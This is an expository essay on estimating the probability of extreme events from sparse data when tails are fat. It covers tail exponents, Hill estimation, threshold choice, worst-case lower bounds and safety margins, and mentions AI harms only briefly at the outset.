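# Estimating the probability of extreme events from sparse data when tails are fat, and what it means for AI risk

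## Fat tails, tail exponents and how rare events are estimated

In some domains, a few very large events cause most of the harm. Wars and epidemics are the usual examples, and people disagree about whether harms from AI systems follow the same pattern. A record from such a domain typically contains many small harms, a few moderate ones and no catastrophe. What can we infer from it about the chance of a catastrophe?

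Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of extreme events from sparse data. Engineers and insurers need it because they have to plan dams, dikes and insurance reserves for floods and losses that may never have occurred (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026, *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*). Statisticians fit a curve to the largest observations, then extend it to sizes beyond the record. The tail is the part of the distribution that describes rare, large events, and how far one can trust the extrapolation depends mostly on how fast the tail falls.

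### Frequency, severity and return periods

Frequency is how often harmful events happen, and severity is how large each one is. Statisticians describe severity with the exceedance probability, P(X > x), the chance that an event is larger than a given size x. Frequency times exceedance probability gives the rate of events larger than x. If ten incidents happen a year and one in 1,000 costs more than $100 million, the average time between losses above $100 million, called the return period, is 100 years.

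Hydrologists dislike the term "100-year flood" because it misleads people. The US Geological Survey (USGS) defines it in *100 year flood* as a flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any given year, so such floods can happen two years in a row. The chance of at least one in a century is about 63 per cent. USGS asks for ten or more years of data before anyone calculates a return period, so a 100-year flood level can be an extrapolation from a few decades of river readings. The calculated level changes as new data come in, especially after a huge flood.

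The frequency of incidents is usually easier to estimate than their severity. A hundred incidents in ten years are enough to estimate the yearly rate to within roughly 10 per cent, provided the underlying rate is constant and the incidents are independent. But those hundred incidents may include none near the size that matters.

### Thin tails and fat tails

Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses human heights and city populations to distinguish quantities that have a typical size from those that don't. The tallest and shortest adult men on record measured 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. For American towns and cities, the ratio of largest to smallest population is at least 150,000.

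Heights roughly follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, whose tail is thin. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives the chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the average as 0.00135, or about 1 in 740. At six standard deviations, the chance is about one in a billion. Doubling the deviation makes the event more than a million times rarer, and doubling it again reduces the probability by a far larger factor.

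A fat tail is one in which the exceedance probability falls roughly as a power of size, which is far more slowly. The simplest case is the Pareto law:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(-α), for x above some minimum m.

The power α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. In Taleb's hypothetical example of wealth, 1 person in 250 has more than $2 million, 1 in 1,000 more than $4 million, and 1 in 4,000 more than $8 million. Each time the threshold doubles, the share of people above it falls by a factor of four, so α is 2. That factor stays the same at every higher level of wealth. An event ten times larger is 100 times rarer when α is 2, but only 10 times rarer when α is 1.

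| α | An event 10 times larger is rarer by a factor of | An event 100 times larger is rarer by a factor of | Variance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | finite | finite |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | infinite | finite |
| 1.5 | 32 | 1,000 | infinite | finite |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.8 | 6 | 40 | infinite | infinite |

The two kinds of tail also produce disasters differently, with a terrible total coming from many bad events under thin tails and usually from a single event under fat tails. Taleb observes that if two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each, but if two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000.

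### When the mean and the variance become infinite

The last two columns of the table can be explained by sorting harms into brackets, each running from some size to double that size. Moving up one bracket doubles the harm per event and divides the number of events by 2^α. At α = 2, each bracket has a quarter as many events as the one below it, so it adds half as much to the mean, and the mean is finite. At α = 1, each bracket has half as many events, which exactly offsets the doubled harm, so every bracket adds the same amount. The mean is then infinite because there is no last bracket.

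The same reasoning applies to the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Squared size quadruples from one bracket to the next, so the sum grows without limit if the number of events falls by a factor of four or less per bracket, which happens when α is 2 or below.

An infinite mean sounds like nonsense, since anyone can average a list of real losses and get a finite number. Newman replies that the number is finite every time but varies enormously from one sample to the next, and must now and then be huge. The average of one sample is then no reliable guide to the next. The largest value in a sample of n events grows roughly as n^(1/α), so at α = 1 a record ten times as long will typically contain a worst event ten times as bad. (Strictly, most real harms have a ceiling. No war can kill more people than are alive, and so the true mean is finite. But when the ceiling lies far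 above everything in the record, sample averages behave much as they would without one.)

### What α means in different papers

Many papers use α for a different exponent. In Newman and in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), α is the exponent of the probability density, the curve whose area over a range gives the chance of landing in that range. The chance of exceeding x is the area beyond x, and its exponent is one smaller, so the density exponent is always α + 1 in the notation used here. Clauset and colleagues write that their exponent typically lies between 2 and 3, which corresponds to between 1 and 2 for exceedance probabilities. In that range the mean is finite and the variance is infinite.

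Confusing the density exponent with the tail exponent matters most near the boundary between a finite and an infinite mean. Newman reports a density exponent of 1.80 for the intensity of 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured as battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries involved. The tail exponent is therefore 0.80, and the fitted law has an infinite mean. A reader who took 1.80 for the tail exponent would wrongly conclude that the mean is finite, and would get a probability 100 times too small when extrapolating to an intensity 100 times the starting point of the fit. Extreme value theorists often use a third notation, the shape parameter ξ (xi), which equals 1/α for fat tails, so a larger ξ means a fatter tail.

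### The general form, and the factor L

Few real quantities follow an exact Pareto law over their whole range. The general definition of a power-law tail, which Taleb and most of the literature use, is

P(X > x) = L(x) x^(-α),

where L is a "slowly varying" function. In plain words, L is a correction factor that hardly changes when the size doubles, provided the size is already large. A constant qualifies. So does a logarithm: going from one million to two million raises the logarithm by only 5 per cent, while x^(-1) halves. Far enough out the power does nearly all the work, and on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes the tail looks like a straight line with slope -α.

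The formula doesn't specify how far into the tail the line becomes nearly straight. L can still bend it at moderate sizes, which are the sizes for which data exist. L also sets the line's height, so two domains with the same α can differ tenfold in the probability of a given disaster.

### Estimating a tail from the largest values

If the power law holds only in the tail, it makes sense to ignore the rest of the data. Hill (1975), in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution*, proposed doing so, assuming a form for the tail and none for the distribution as a whole. The procedure is to choose a threshold u, keep the k values above it, and average the logarithms of their ratios to u. The Hill estimate of α is one divided by that average:

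α̂ = k / [ln(X₁/u) + ln(X₂/u) + … + ln(X_k/u)].

In an invented example, a firm has logged 100 incidents in ten years, and the six most expensive cost 60, 30, 20, 15, 12 and 10 million dollars. If the threshold is 10 million, five losses exceed it, so k = 5. The ratios of these losses to the threshold are 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2, and their natural logarithms are 1.79, 1.10, 0.69, 0.41 and 0.18. The logarithms sum to 4.17 and average 0.83, so the Hill estimate of the tail exponent is 1/0.83, or about 1.2.

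Now extend the line. Five incidents in 100 exceeded $10 million, so for larger losses

P(X > x) ≈ 0.05 × (x/10)^(-1.2), with x in millions of dollars.

This gives about 1 incident in 5,000 with a loss above $1 billion. The firm has ten incidents a year, so the return period is about 500 years. Solving the formula for the loss with a return period of 100 years gives about $260 million, more than four times the worst loss in the record.

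This answer is less certain than it looks. The standard error of the Hill estimate is roughly α divided by the square root of k, or 0.54 here. Within one standard error of the estimated α, the return period for the billion-dollar loss ranges from about 40 years to about 6,000. Nobody would rely on five values in practice, but the range would still be wide if the record were four times as long. With 20 losses above the threshold and the same estimate of 1.2, the one-standard-error range would be about 150 to 1,700 years.

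People often estimate the tail exponent by drawing a straight line through the points on a logarithmic graph, which may seem simpler than using Hill's formula but can be inaccurate. Newman tested both methods on a million artificial numbers with a known tail exponent of 1.5. A least-squares line through the histogram gave 1.26, with a stated error of only 0.02, while a formula equivalent to Hill's gave 1.500. Those numbers did follow a power law, however. The formula returns the best-fitting power law for any data, and Clauset and colleagues warn that its result doesn't show whether a power law is the right model, so separate tests of fit are needed.

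### Choosing the threshold

The worked example took the threshold as given, but choosing it is the hardest step. According to *Extremes and regular variation* (2020), a very high threshold throws away information and may leave too little data, while a low one lets in ordinary events, which reflect the shape of the distribution away from the tail and distort the estimate. In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold that balances these problems. They suggest a working minimum of about 20 values above the threshold, whatever the size of the full sample. They also note that analysts often pick a threshold and then ignore the uncertainty this choice introduces.

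Analysts often use a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every possible k, to look for a range of k where the estimate stays level. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, showed that plotting the same estimates in a different way is more informative unless the data come from an exact Pareto distribution.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem is the theoretical justification for modelling a tail using only the observations above a threshold. It states that, for a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a threshold approach a single family of distributions, the generalized Pareto, as the threshold rises. This result holds only in the limit, so at any threshold low enough to leave data above it, the fit is an approximation of unknown quality.

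Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, noted that the condition behind his method holds for all common continuous distributions, which is why the method works in fields as different as rainfall and finance. The family has two parameters, a scale and a shape ξ. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail, zero gives an exponential one, and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at a maximum. Convergence can be very slow. The limiting shape for the normal distribution is zero, but Belzile and Davison report that fits to normal data give a negative value for all practical purposes. They don't regard this as fatal, because the fitted curve may still extrapolate usefully to the sizes an application needs, though whether it does depends on the case.

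### The exponent, the probability and the expected harm

Arguments about whether one "can estimate the tail" often do not distinguish between the exponent α, the probability of a particular extreme event, and the expected harm.

The exponent describes how fast the tail falls, but it is seldom the quantity people ultimately want. An imprecise estimate of it does not always make the estimates that depend on it unreliable. Belzile and Davison fitted tails to 3,311 summer rainfall totals recorded in Padova between 1878 and 2016. As they moved the threshold, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape varied considerably, but the estimated 100-year rainfall stayed roughly constant because errors in scale and shape partly cancelled. With the Hill estimator, the 100-year estimate rose steadily as they included more data.

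The probability of a given extreme event depends on α, on the height of the line and on how far out the event lies. Errors in α matter more the further out the event is. Gösgens and colleagues show that if an estimate puts α too high by a fraction θ, the extrapolated probability of an event x times the threshold is too small by a factor of x^(θα). In the invented example, estimating α as 1.5 when it is 1.2 makes an event 100 times the threshold look about 4 times too rare, and an event 10,000 times the threshold about 16 times too rare. Underestimating α overstates the danger, which wastes money on protection but does not make a dike more likely to fail.

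Expected harm depends on how far events exceed a given level, as well as on how likely they are to exceed it. Taleb criticises the common shortcut of multiplying the probability of exceeding a level by the harm at that level. With thin tails the shortcut is nearly right, because normal observations beyond three standard deviations average only about 3.3 standard deviations. With a Pareto tail, events beyond a level K average K × α/(α - 1). This average is 2K at α = 2, 6K at α = 1.2, and infinite at α = 1 or below.

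A small change in the tail exponent can therefore change the expected harm much more than the probability. Suppose the true exponent in the invented example were 1.05 instead of 1.2. The chance that an incident costs more than $1 billion would double, from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,500. The expected cost of such losses, averaged over all incidents, would rise sevenfold, from $1.2 million to more than $8 million. At α = 1 the probability would change little further, but the expected cost would be infinite. So it may be possible to estimate the chance of a billion-dollar loss even when the average loss can't be estimated, and an insurer can't work out the average loss to charge for from that chance alone.

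## The case that sparse data cannot fix the probability of extreme events

The hypothetical firm in the previous section estimated a return period of 500 years for a billion-dollar loss, although its worst loss so far was $60 million. That estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the tail keeps the same exponent beyond the data.

### What a record without a catastrophe shows

Take a kind of disaster that has not happened in n years, and assume that its yearly probability p is constant and that the years are independent. The chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 - p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

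p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n).

Ten years without a disaster give a 95 per cent upper bound of 26 per cent on its annual probability, and four years give 53 per cent. The four-year bound is so high because even a disaster with a 50 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 6 per cent chance of not happening in four years. For longer records of n years, the bound is roughly 3/n, so it falls to 3 per cent after a century and to 1 in 1,000 only after about 3,000 years.

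The lower bound is zero however long the record, because an impossible event would leave the same record. So ten quiet years are compatible with a yearly probability anywhere from 0 to 26 per cent. They are still evidence against higher probabilities, since a disaster with a yearly chance of one half would have had only about 1 chance in 1,000 of not happening in ten years. But people who plan dams or insurance reserves usually want to tell a yearly chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000, and ten quiet years are almost equally likely under both.

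Smaller incidents add some information. If a firm has logged 100 independent incidents, the chance that the next one will be the largest so far is 1 in 101, since each of the 101 is equally likely to be the largest. As Taleb points out, this probability doesn't depend on how fat the tail is, but the share of expected harm that comes from record-breaking incidents does. With 100 observations from an exact Pareto law, values above the largest observation account on average for about 9 per cent of the true mean when α is 2, and about 43 per cent when α is 1.2. A firm can therefore know fairly well how often it will break its record and still have no data on the sizes of incident that account for much of its expected loss.

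### Attaching a different tail beyond the data

Gösgens and colleagues use a short argument to show how little a sample restricts the tail. They take any distribution of event sizes and find the size that only 1 event in t exceeds. They leave the distribution unchanged up to that size and replace the rest with a power-law tail, which can have any exponent. The new distribution is fat-tailed with that exponent, because the definition of a fat tail restricts only what happens as event size grows without limit. The chance that at least one of n independent observations lands where the new tail begins or beyond is at most n/t.

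Suppose there are 50 observations and the splice sits at the 1-in-5,000 level, so that at most 1 per cent of samples contain an observation beyond it. Suppose also that the tail's exponent beyond the splice could be either 2 or 0.5. For an event 100 times larger than the splice, an exponent of 2 gives a probability of 1 in 50 million, while an exponent of 0.5 gives 1 in 50,000, which is 1,000 times higher, and also makes the mean infinite. In at least 99 per cent of samples, no observation falls beyond the splice, and both versions of the tail would have produced the same data with exactly the same probability. A better estimator can't help, because it would have to give different answers for identical data.

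A Bayesian who starts with a prior opinion about the tail and updates it does no better here. Updating multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of how probable the data are under each hypothesis, and this ratio is exactly one when no observation passes the splice. Someone who began by thinking the two tails equally likely still thinks so after 50 observations. Taleb makes the general point that no Bayesian technique can create information, so the result depends on having a reliable prior. Forecasting tournaments can partly test whether expert forecasters have one.

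The tail's exponent can change anywhere beyond the data, gradually or sharply, so the splicing argument doesn't depend on a change just where the data run out. Such changes are also plausible. A river does little damage until it overtops its levees, and then it floods a city. The tail can also bend the other way, towards a ceiling that makes the largest events impossible. The objection that splices are contrived still has some force, because anyone who takes every possible splice seriously has given up extrapolation, and engineers who build dikes can't do that. The splicing argument implies that these engineers rely on something besides the data, but they may be right to do so.

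Data can also rule out a thin tail more easily than they can establish one. Under a normal distribution, the chance of landing more than ten standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 10^23. Taleb compares this with a chance of 1 in 203 under a fat-tailed distribution with the same scale and α = 2. Someone 99.9 per cent sure of the normal distribution would have to abandon it after one such event. No run of quiet days can establish a thin tail, because the tail may become fat only beyond the largest move seen so far. Taleb's example is the Argentine stock market, whose tail looked much fatter after a one-day crash on 12 August 2019.

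### A guarantee for every fat tail

A planner may not need the exact exponent. Overestimating α is the dangerous mistake, so a method guaranteed to make it only rarely might be enough. That guarantee can take two importantly different forms.

In the weaker form, the chance of overestimating α falls towards zero for each fat-tailed distribution as data accumulate. Gösgens and colleagues construct a conservative estimator with this property, but the amount of data it needs depends on the distribution. If the tail has a distant splice, the estimate can't reflect the true exponent until the sample is large enough to include values beyond the splice, and nobody knows where that is. A planner with a fixed record would want the stronger, uniform form, in which one sample size is enough for every fat-tailed distribution.

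Gösgens and colleagues prove that only useless estimators can meet the uniform guarantee. Suppose an estimator that meets it receives a sample from an ordinary distribution with an exponent of 2. A distribution with a far enough splice and a true exponent of 0.1 would almost certainly have produced a sample just like this one. The guarantee covers that distribution too, so the estimate must nearly always be 0.1 or lower. The same reasoning applies to 0.01 and every smaller positive number, so the estimate has to approach zero whatever the data are. With an exponent near zero, the tail hardly falls, and an event a million times larger is about as likely as the original one. The estimator avoids understating the danger only because it gives this same answer for every river.

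One response is to limit how far the tail may depart from an exact power law, as *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022) does. The paper proves that any confidence interval that covers the true exponent with the promised probability for every tail in the resulting family must be at least about as wide as the largest bias the family allows. It also constructs an interval with this coverage. But the data do not determine how strict the limit should be, so the analyst has to choose it, and a stricter limit gives a narrower interval.

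The bias comes from using observations that are not far enough into the tail. Boucheron and Thomas (2015), in *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity*, describe it as the main source of difficulty in the problem. For any true exponent and any rule for choosing how many of the largest observations to use, there is some fat-tailed distribution for which the bias of the Hill estimator shrinks arbitrarily slowly. So even if an estimator is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge to the right value as data accumulate, we cannot infer from this how close an estimate is after 100 observations or after a million.

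### Two distributions that are hard to tell apart

A working statistician will reply that nobody needs protection against every conceivable tail, only against reasonable ones. So how accurate can an estimate be when the tail is well behaved? Novak (2014), in *Lower bounds to the accuracy of inference on heavy tails*, answers this for tails of the form

P(X > x) = c x^(-α) (1 + correction), where the correction is at most a constant times x^(-bα).

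The number b measures how quickly the tail approaches a pure power law. Each time events become ten times rarer, the limit on the correction shrinks by a factor of 10^b. That factor is 10 when b = 1 but only about 1.8 when b = 1/4, in which case the tail can keep bending far into the region where data are scarce.

Novak's proof uses two distributions. The first is an exact Pareto law with exponent α and minimum size 1. The second is identical up to some size, then bends to a slightly larger exponent, α + γ. The proof sets γ = q^b, where q is the share of events beyond the bend in the first distribution. This keeps the second distribution inside the permitted family. A bend farther out in the tail affects fewer observations, but it must also be smaller.

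The next step is to ask how large γ can be before a sample reveals which distribution produced it. Only the share q of observations carries any information about the bend, and a change of γ in the exponent is a weak signal, whose strength grows with the square of γ. The evidence in the whole sample is therefore of the order of n × q × γ²/α². If this is about 1 or less, a sample from one distribution could easily have come from the other. Since q = γ^(1/b), the two remain hard to distinguish as long as γ is no larger than about

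γ = (α²/n)^(b/(2b+1)).

An estimator returns one number for each sample. If either distribution could plausibly have produced the sample, that number can't be close to both α and α + γ, so under at least one of the distributions the estimate will often miss by γ/2 or more. By Novak's bound, the chance of such a miss at the value of γ just given is at least about 19 per cent, whatever estimator is used.

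With 100 observations and α = 1.5, the formula gives γ = 0.28 when b is 1. About 28 observations then lie beyond the bend, but the sample can't reliably distinguish an exponent of 1.5 from one of 1.78. When b is 1/4, γ rises to 0.53, only about 8 observations lie beyond the bend, and the sample can't reliably distinguish 1.5 from 2.03. Errors are often larger in practice, because the bound considers only two candidates and analysts face many more.

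Peter Hall and A. H. Welsh found the same rate in 1984, when they proved that no estimator's error can shrink faster than n^(-b/(2b+1)) across a family of this kind. Their theorem applies in the limit as the sample grows, while Novak's bound applies to finite samples and has explicit constants. At this rate, halving the error takes 2^(2+1/b) times as much data, which is 8 times at b = 1 and 64 times at b = 1/4.

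| b | Error shrinks no faster than | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction (exact Pareto) | n^(-1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 2 | n^(-2/5) | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| 1 | n^(-1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1/2 | n^(-1/4) | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 1/4 | n^(-1/6) | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |

Small values of b occur even in familiar distributions. Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, has b = 2/ν, where ν is both its number of "degrees of freedom" and its tail exponent. Boucheron and Thomas run simulations on four versions of it, with ν from 1 to 10. At ν = 10, b is 0.2 and halving the error takes 128 times as much data.

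The Hill estimator shows where these rates come from. Its random error shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the number of large observations it uses, but its bias grows as (k/n)^b. The total error is smallest when the two are about equal, which happens when k grows as n^(2b/(2b+1)), and it is then of the order n^(-b/(2b+1)). The Hill estimator therefore attains the best possible rate with a well-chosen k. Leaving aside a constant that depends on the distribution, 1,000 observations give about 100 usable ones at b = 1, but only 10 at b = 1/4. Reaching Belzile and Davison's working minimum of 20 at b = 1/4 would require 8,000 observations.

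The height of the tail, given by the constant c, is harder to estimate than its slope. Hall and Welsh showed, and Novak confirmed, that the best possible rate of convergence is slower for c by a factor of ln n, which is about 7 for 1,000 observations. This is because c is the height of the line when extended back from the tail to a size of 1, and any error in the slope grows over that distance.

### Not knowing b

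The parameter b describes how the tail departs from a power law. The analyst would have to estimate it using the same few observations that barely determine the power law itself. With only 30 scattered points, a slight curve looks much like a straight line with noise. The splicing problem also applies, because b describes the tail at sizes beyond those in any sample.

Not knowing b adds little to the error of the estimate itself. Boucheron and Thomas study a rule that chooses k without knowing b. It adds observations from the largest downwards for as long as the new estimate differs from the earlier ones by no more than ordinary random fluctuation. They show that the rule's error exceeds the best rate by a factor of at most about (ln ln n)^(b/(2b+1)), and that this matches a known lower bound, so no other rule can avoid the loss. At b = 1 this factor is 1.3 for 10,000 observations and 1.4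 for a million.

Not knowing b does more harm to the error bar than to the estimate itself. An analyst who doesn't know b can produce an estimate nearly as good as one made by an analyst who does, but can't tell how accurate it is. The same sample may be compatible with both b = 1 and b = 1/4, and the error is much larger if b = 1/4. The usual error bar, α divided by √k, covers only random scatter, not bias.

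Cadena (2018), in *A note on the best attainable rates of convergence*, wrongly claims that the Hall–Welsh rate is not the true limit and that the bound can be improved, so the table above needs no change. Hall and Welsh showed that any margin of error an estimator reliably meets across the family must shrink more slowly than n^(-b/(2b+1)). Cadena's theorem replaces the power b/(2b+1) with any power at least as large, so it proves only that the margin shrinks more slowly than a quantity that itself shrinks at least as fast as n^(-b/(2b+1)). This already follows from the original result. Novak's proof, which uses a simpler pair of distributions, also gives the original rate.

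### Errors grow with distance from the data

A modest error in α produces a large error in the extrapolated probability. Suppose 25 observations exceed the threshold, the tail above it is an exact power law, and the true α is 1.5. The standard error of the Hill estimate is 1.5/√25, or 0.3, so the range within two standard errors of the true value is 0.9 to 2.1. The table gives the chance that an event above the threshold also exceeds a given multiple of it.

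| Multiple of the threshold | α = 2.1 | α = 1.5 (true) | α = 0.9 | Highest chance divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 126 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 8 | 16 |
| 100 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 63 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 500 | 4,000 |

If events pass the threshold once a year, the return period of the largest event in the table ranges from 500 years at α = 0.9 to 2 million years at α = 2.1. A planner might spend heavily on protection against a 500-year event but would probably ignore a 2-million-year one. The mean is also infinite at α = 0.9, while both the mean and the variance are finite at α = 2.1.

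More data would help, but slowly. Narrowing the range for the probability of the event 1,000 times the threshold from a factor of 4,000 to a factor of 10 takes about 324 observations above the threshold, 13 times as many. At one observation a year, that means waiting another three centuries. Lowering the threshold yields more observations at once but introduces bias. Gösgens and colleagues show that when the bias is upward and large compared with the random error, the Hill estimator overestimates α almost every time. The analyst then gets a narrow range around an estimate that understates the probability of extreme events.

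The table covers a favourable case, in which the power law needs no splice or correction, and the observations are independent and come from a process that doesn't change over time. In this case, 25 observations are of some use for estimating the probability of an event ten times the threshold, where the range is a factor of 16, but they are close to useless for an event 1,000 times the threshold.

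### Averages from fat-tailed samples

Estimating the mean loss by averaging past losses assumes that losses worse than any on record contribute nothing to it. Someone who distrusts fitted curves may prefer this method because it involves no extrapolation and so looks cautious.

Taleb, in *The Law of Large Numbers in the Real World*, a set of lecture slides, observes that the mean of a fat-tailed sample usually falls below the true mean. When the tail exponent α is between 1 and 2 and only losses have a fat tail, the share of sample means that fall short approaches 1/α as the samples grow. That is two-thirds of samples when α is 1.5, 83 per cent when α is 1.2 and 95 per cent when α is 1.05. The sample mean is still unbiased, because the few samples that contain a gigantic event pull the average over all possible samples up to the true mean. But a firm or an insurer has only one sample, and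 its mean is probably too low.

The shortfall can be large. Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo examined deaths in wars, rescaled to today's world population. For conflicts with at least 10,000 deaths, the recorded average was about 9 million, while the mean they estimated by fitting a tail to the data was 31 million. The ratio of the estimated mean to the recorded average stayed between 3.3 and 3.8 as they raised the minimum from 10,000 to 500,000 deaths. The larger figure is an extrapolation and depends on the shape they chose for the tail. Still, the comparison shows how much of the expected harm may be missing even from a record that spans many centuries.

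Taleb measures how much data a reliable average needs by calculating how many fat-tailed observations give a sample mean as accurate as the mean of 30 observations from a normal distribution. He defines the error as the average absolute distance between the sample mean and the true mean, because the standard deviation is infinite when α is below 2. The figures below are for one-tailed "stable" distributions, the family that sums of fat-tailed quantities approach when α is below 2. The last column is derived from the rate at which the error shrinks as the number of observations n grows, which is n^(-(1-1/α)).

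| α | Observations needed to match 30 normal ones | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 30 | 4 times |
| 1.75 | 79 | 5 times |
| 1.5 | 737 | 8 times |
| 1.375 | 8,632 | 13 times |
| 1.25 | 1.88 million | 32 times |
| 1.125 | 1.86 × 10^14 | 512 times |

For the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land, α is about 1.16 and Taleb puts the required number of observations at about 10^11. An earlier paper, *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018), takes α to be about 1.14 for the same pattern and gives more than 10^9. Both numbers are far larger than any record of disasters. The steep dependence on α matters more than the gap between the two figures: lowering α from 1.25 to 1.125 multiplies the requirement by 100 million. An analyst whose estimate of α has a standard error of 0.3 can't tell whether the record is nearly long enough or far too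 short.

The 2018 paper also argues that a finite variance offers no protection, but its numbers on this point look too pessimistic. It gives 120 as the number of observations needed for a Student's t-distribution with α = 3, while a direct calculation of the same quantity gives fewer than 50. The measure is therefore most informative for exponents well below 2, where the sample mean is close to useless.

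In his slides, Taleb writes that "We cannot use the mean to estimate the mean" and recommends estimating the tail exponent α first, then calculating the mean from it. In his simulations of a Pareto law, the sample mean's average error was twice that of the calculated mean with 1,000 observations, and 4.7 times with 100,000. This advantage depends on knowing that the data follow a Pareto law. It also weakens when α is close to 1, because small errors in α then change the calculated mean a great deal, and an estimate of 1 or less gives no finite mean. Taleb assumes that α is above 1 when he derives how such estimates of the mean behave. This assumption about the tail may well be sensible for a quantity with a ceiling, but it doesn't come from the sample.

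### Worst cases and known families

None of these results shows that a catastrophe is likely. The splicing argument can attach a thin tail as easily as a fat one, and the no-event bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate. It is a mistake to infer a probability from a lack of evidence, whether by arguing that the chance must be near 10 per cent because nobody can rule that out, or by treating a record with no events as proof of safety.

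The theorems of Novak and of Hall and Welsh are also worst-case results. They describe how an estimator performs on the hardest distribution in a family, which may be rare in nature. An estimate can still be excellent when the true tail is simple, but the theorems show that the data alone cannot justify a guarantee of accuracy that holds for every distribution in the family.

How pessimistic to be therefore depends on what is already known about the family of distributions. If physics or long experience establishes that the sizes follow an exact Pareto law above a known minimum, every observation above that minimum can be used to estimate α, there is no correction to account for, and the error shrinks as n^(-1/2). With α = 1.5 and 1,000 such observations, the standard error is about 0.05. The two-standard-error range for an event 1,000 times the minimum then narrows to a factor of about 4,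 compared with 4,000 in the earlier example. An analyst who knows only that the tail eventually follows some power law cannot claim this precision from the same 1,000 observations.

The dispute is over where such knowledge comes from. Novak grants that inference is straightforward once one assumes a regular parametric family, a set of distributions that differ only in a few unknown numbers. But he says one usually can't check reliably whether the true distribution belongs to that family. If 50 observations match a power law, they match it equally well whatever the tail does beyond the 1-in-5,000 level, so a test of fit can't show whether the power law holds there.

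## The case that tails can be estimated with assumptions and a safety margin

Someone has to choose the height of a dike without waiting for another three centuries of data. Engineers and actuaries therefore tend to give little weight to worst-case theorems. They assume a plausible shape for the tail, estimate it as well as the data allow, and then add a safety margin. This works well when the assumed shape is right.

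### Getting the mean from the exponent

Suppose losses follow an exact Pareto law with exponent α above a known minimum. If the true α is 1.2, about 95 per cent of samples of 100 losses give an estimate of α between 1.0 and 1.5. The mean equals α/(α - 1) times the minimum, so an estimate of α also gives an estimate of the mean.

In *How to not get fooled by the “Empirical Distribution”*, Salazar (2020) compared this calculated mean with the ordinary sample average. Salazar simulated 100,000 samples of 100 losses and 100,000 samples of 1,000 losses from a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an α of 1.2, whose true mean is 6.

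| Losses per sample | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Average of all estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Sample average | 3.34 | 3.99 | 5.12 | 5.74 |
| 100 | Calculated from α | 4.47 | 5.93 | 8.95 | 67.14 |
| 1,000 | Sample average | 4.16 | 4.64 | 5.42 | 7.66 |
| 1,000 | Calculated from α | 5.42 | 6.00 | 6.71 | 6.16 |

With 100 losses, the typical sample average is a third too low, while the typical calculated mean is almost exactly right.

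The 67 in the second row is high mostly because of a substitution in the code. In about 3 per cent of samples of 100 losses, the estimated α is below 1, so the formula gives no finite mean. Salazar replaces these estimates with 1.0005, which gives a mean of 2,001, and a different replacement would have given a different average. A hundred losses are therefore usually enough, but a few samples give no usable answer. With 1,000 losses this problem practically disappears, and the largest calculated mean in the whole simulation is 47.6. The largest sample average, by contrast, is 189,817, and that one sample raises the average of all 100,000 from about 5.8 to 7.7.

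Taleb recommends this approach too. It works in the simulation because Salazar wrote the Pareto law into the code, but we don't know in advance which distribution real data on rivers or insurance claims follow.

One reason to add a safety margin is that even a correct model can underestimate extreme events when data are few. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) reports 13,000 simulations with samples of 20 to 50 observations, in which the data followed the fitted family. The standard estimate of the shape ξ tended to be too low, which makes the tail look too thin. For the generalized Pareto, an overestimate of the scale partly offset this, but fits extended far into the tail still tended to underestimate the size of extreme events.

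### A safety margin on the exponent

Since overestimating α is the mistake that gets people killed, the obvious precaution is to lower the estimate on purpose. Gösgens and colleagues study the simplest way of doing it, which is to multiply the Hill estimate by 1 - θ, where θ is a margin between 0 and 1. They prove that the chance of still overstating α falls roughly as

exp(-k f(θ)), with f(θ) = -θ - ln(1 - θ),

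where k is the number of observations above the threshold.

With 100 observations and a margin of 0.2, f(0.2) is 0.0231, and the formula gives exp(-2.31), or about 10 per cent. For an exact Pareto tail, this is an upper bound on the chance that the estimate with the margin overstates α, and the true chance is about 2 per cent. The ordinary Hill estimate, which has no margin, would overstate α in about half of all samples.

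A fixed safety margin permanently biases the estimate. If the true α is 1.5, the adjusted estimate settles at 1.2, and an event 100 times the threshold then looks four times as likely as it is. A planner with more data can reduce the bias by using a smaller margin, but halving the margin takes about four times as many observations, because f(θ) is close to θ²/2 for small margins.

| Margin θ | Observations needed for a 1-in-1,000 chance of overstating α | How far the estimate exaggerates the chance of an event 100 times the threshold (true α = 1.5) |
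|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,290 | 2 times |
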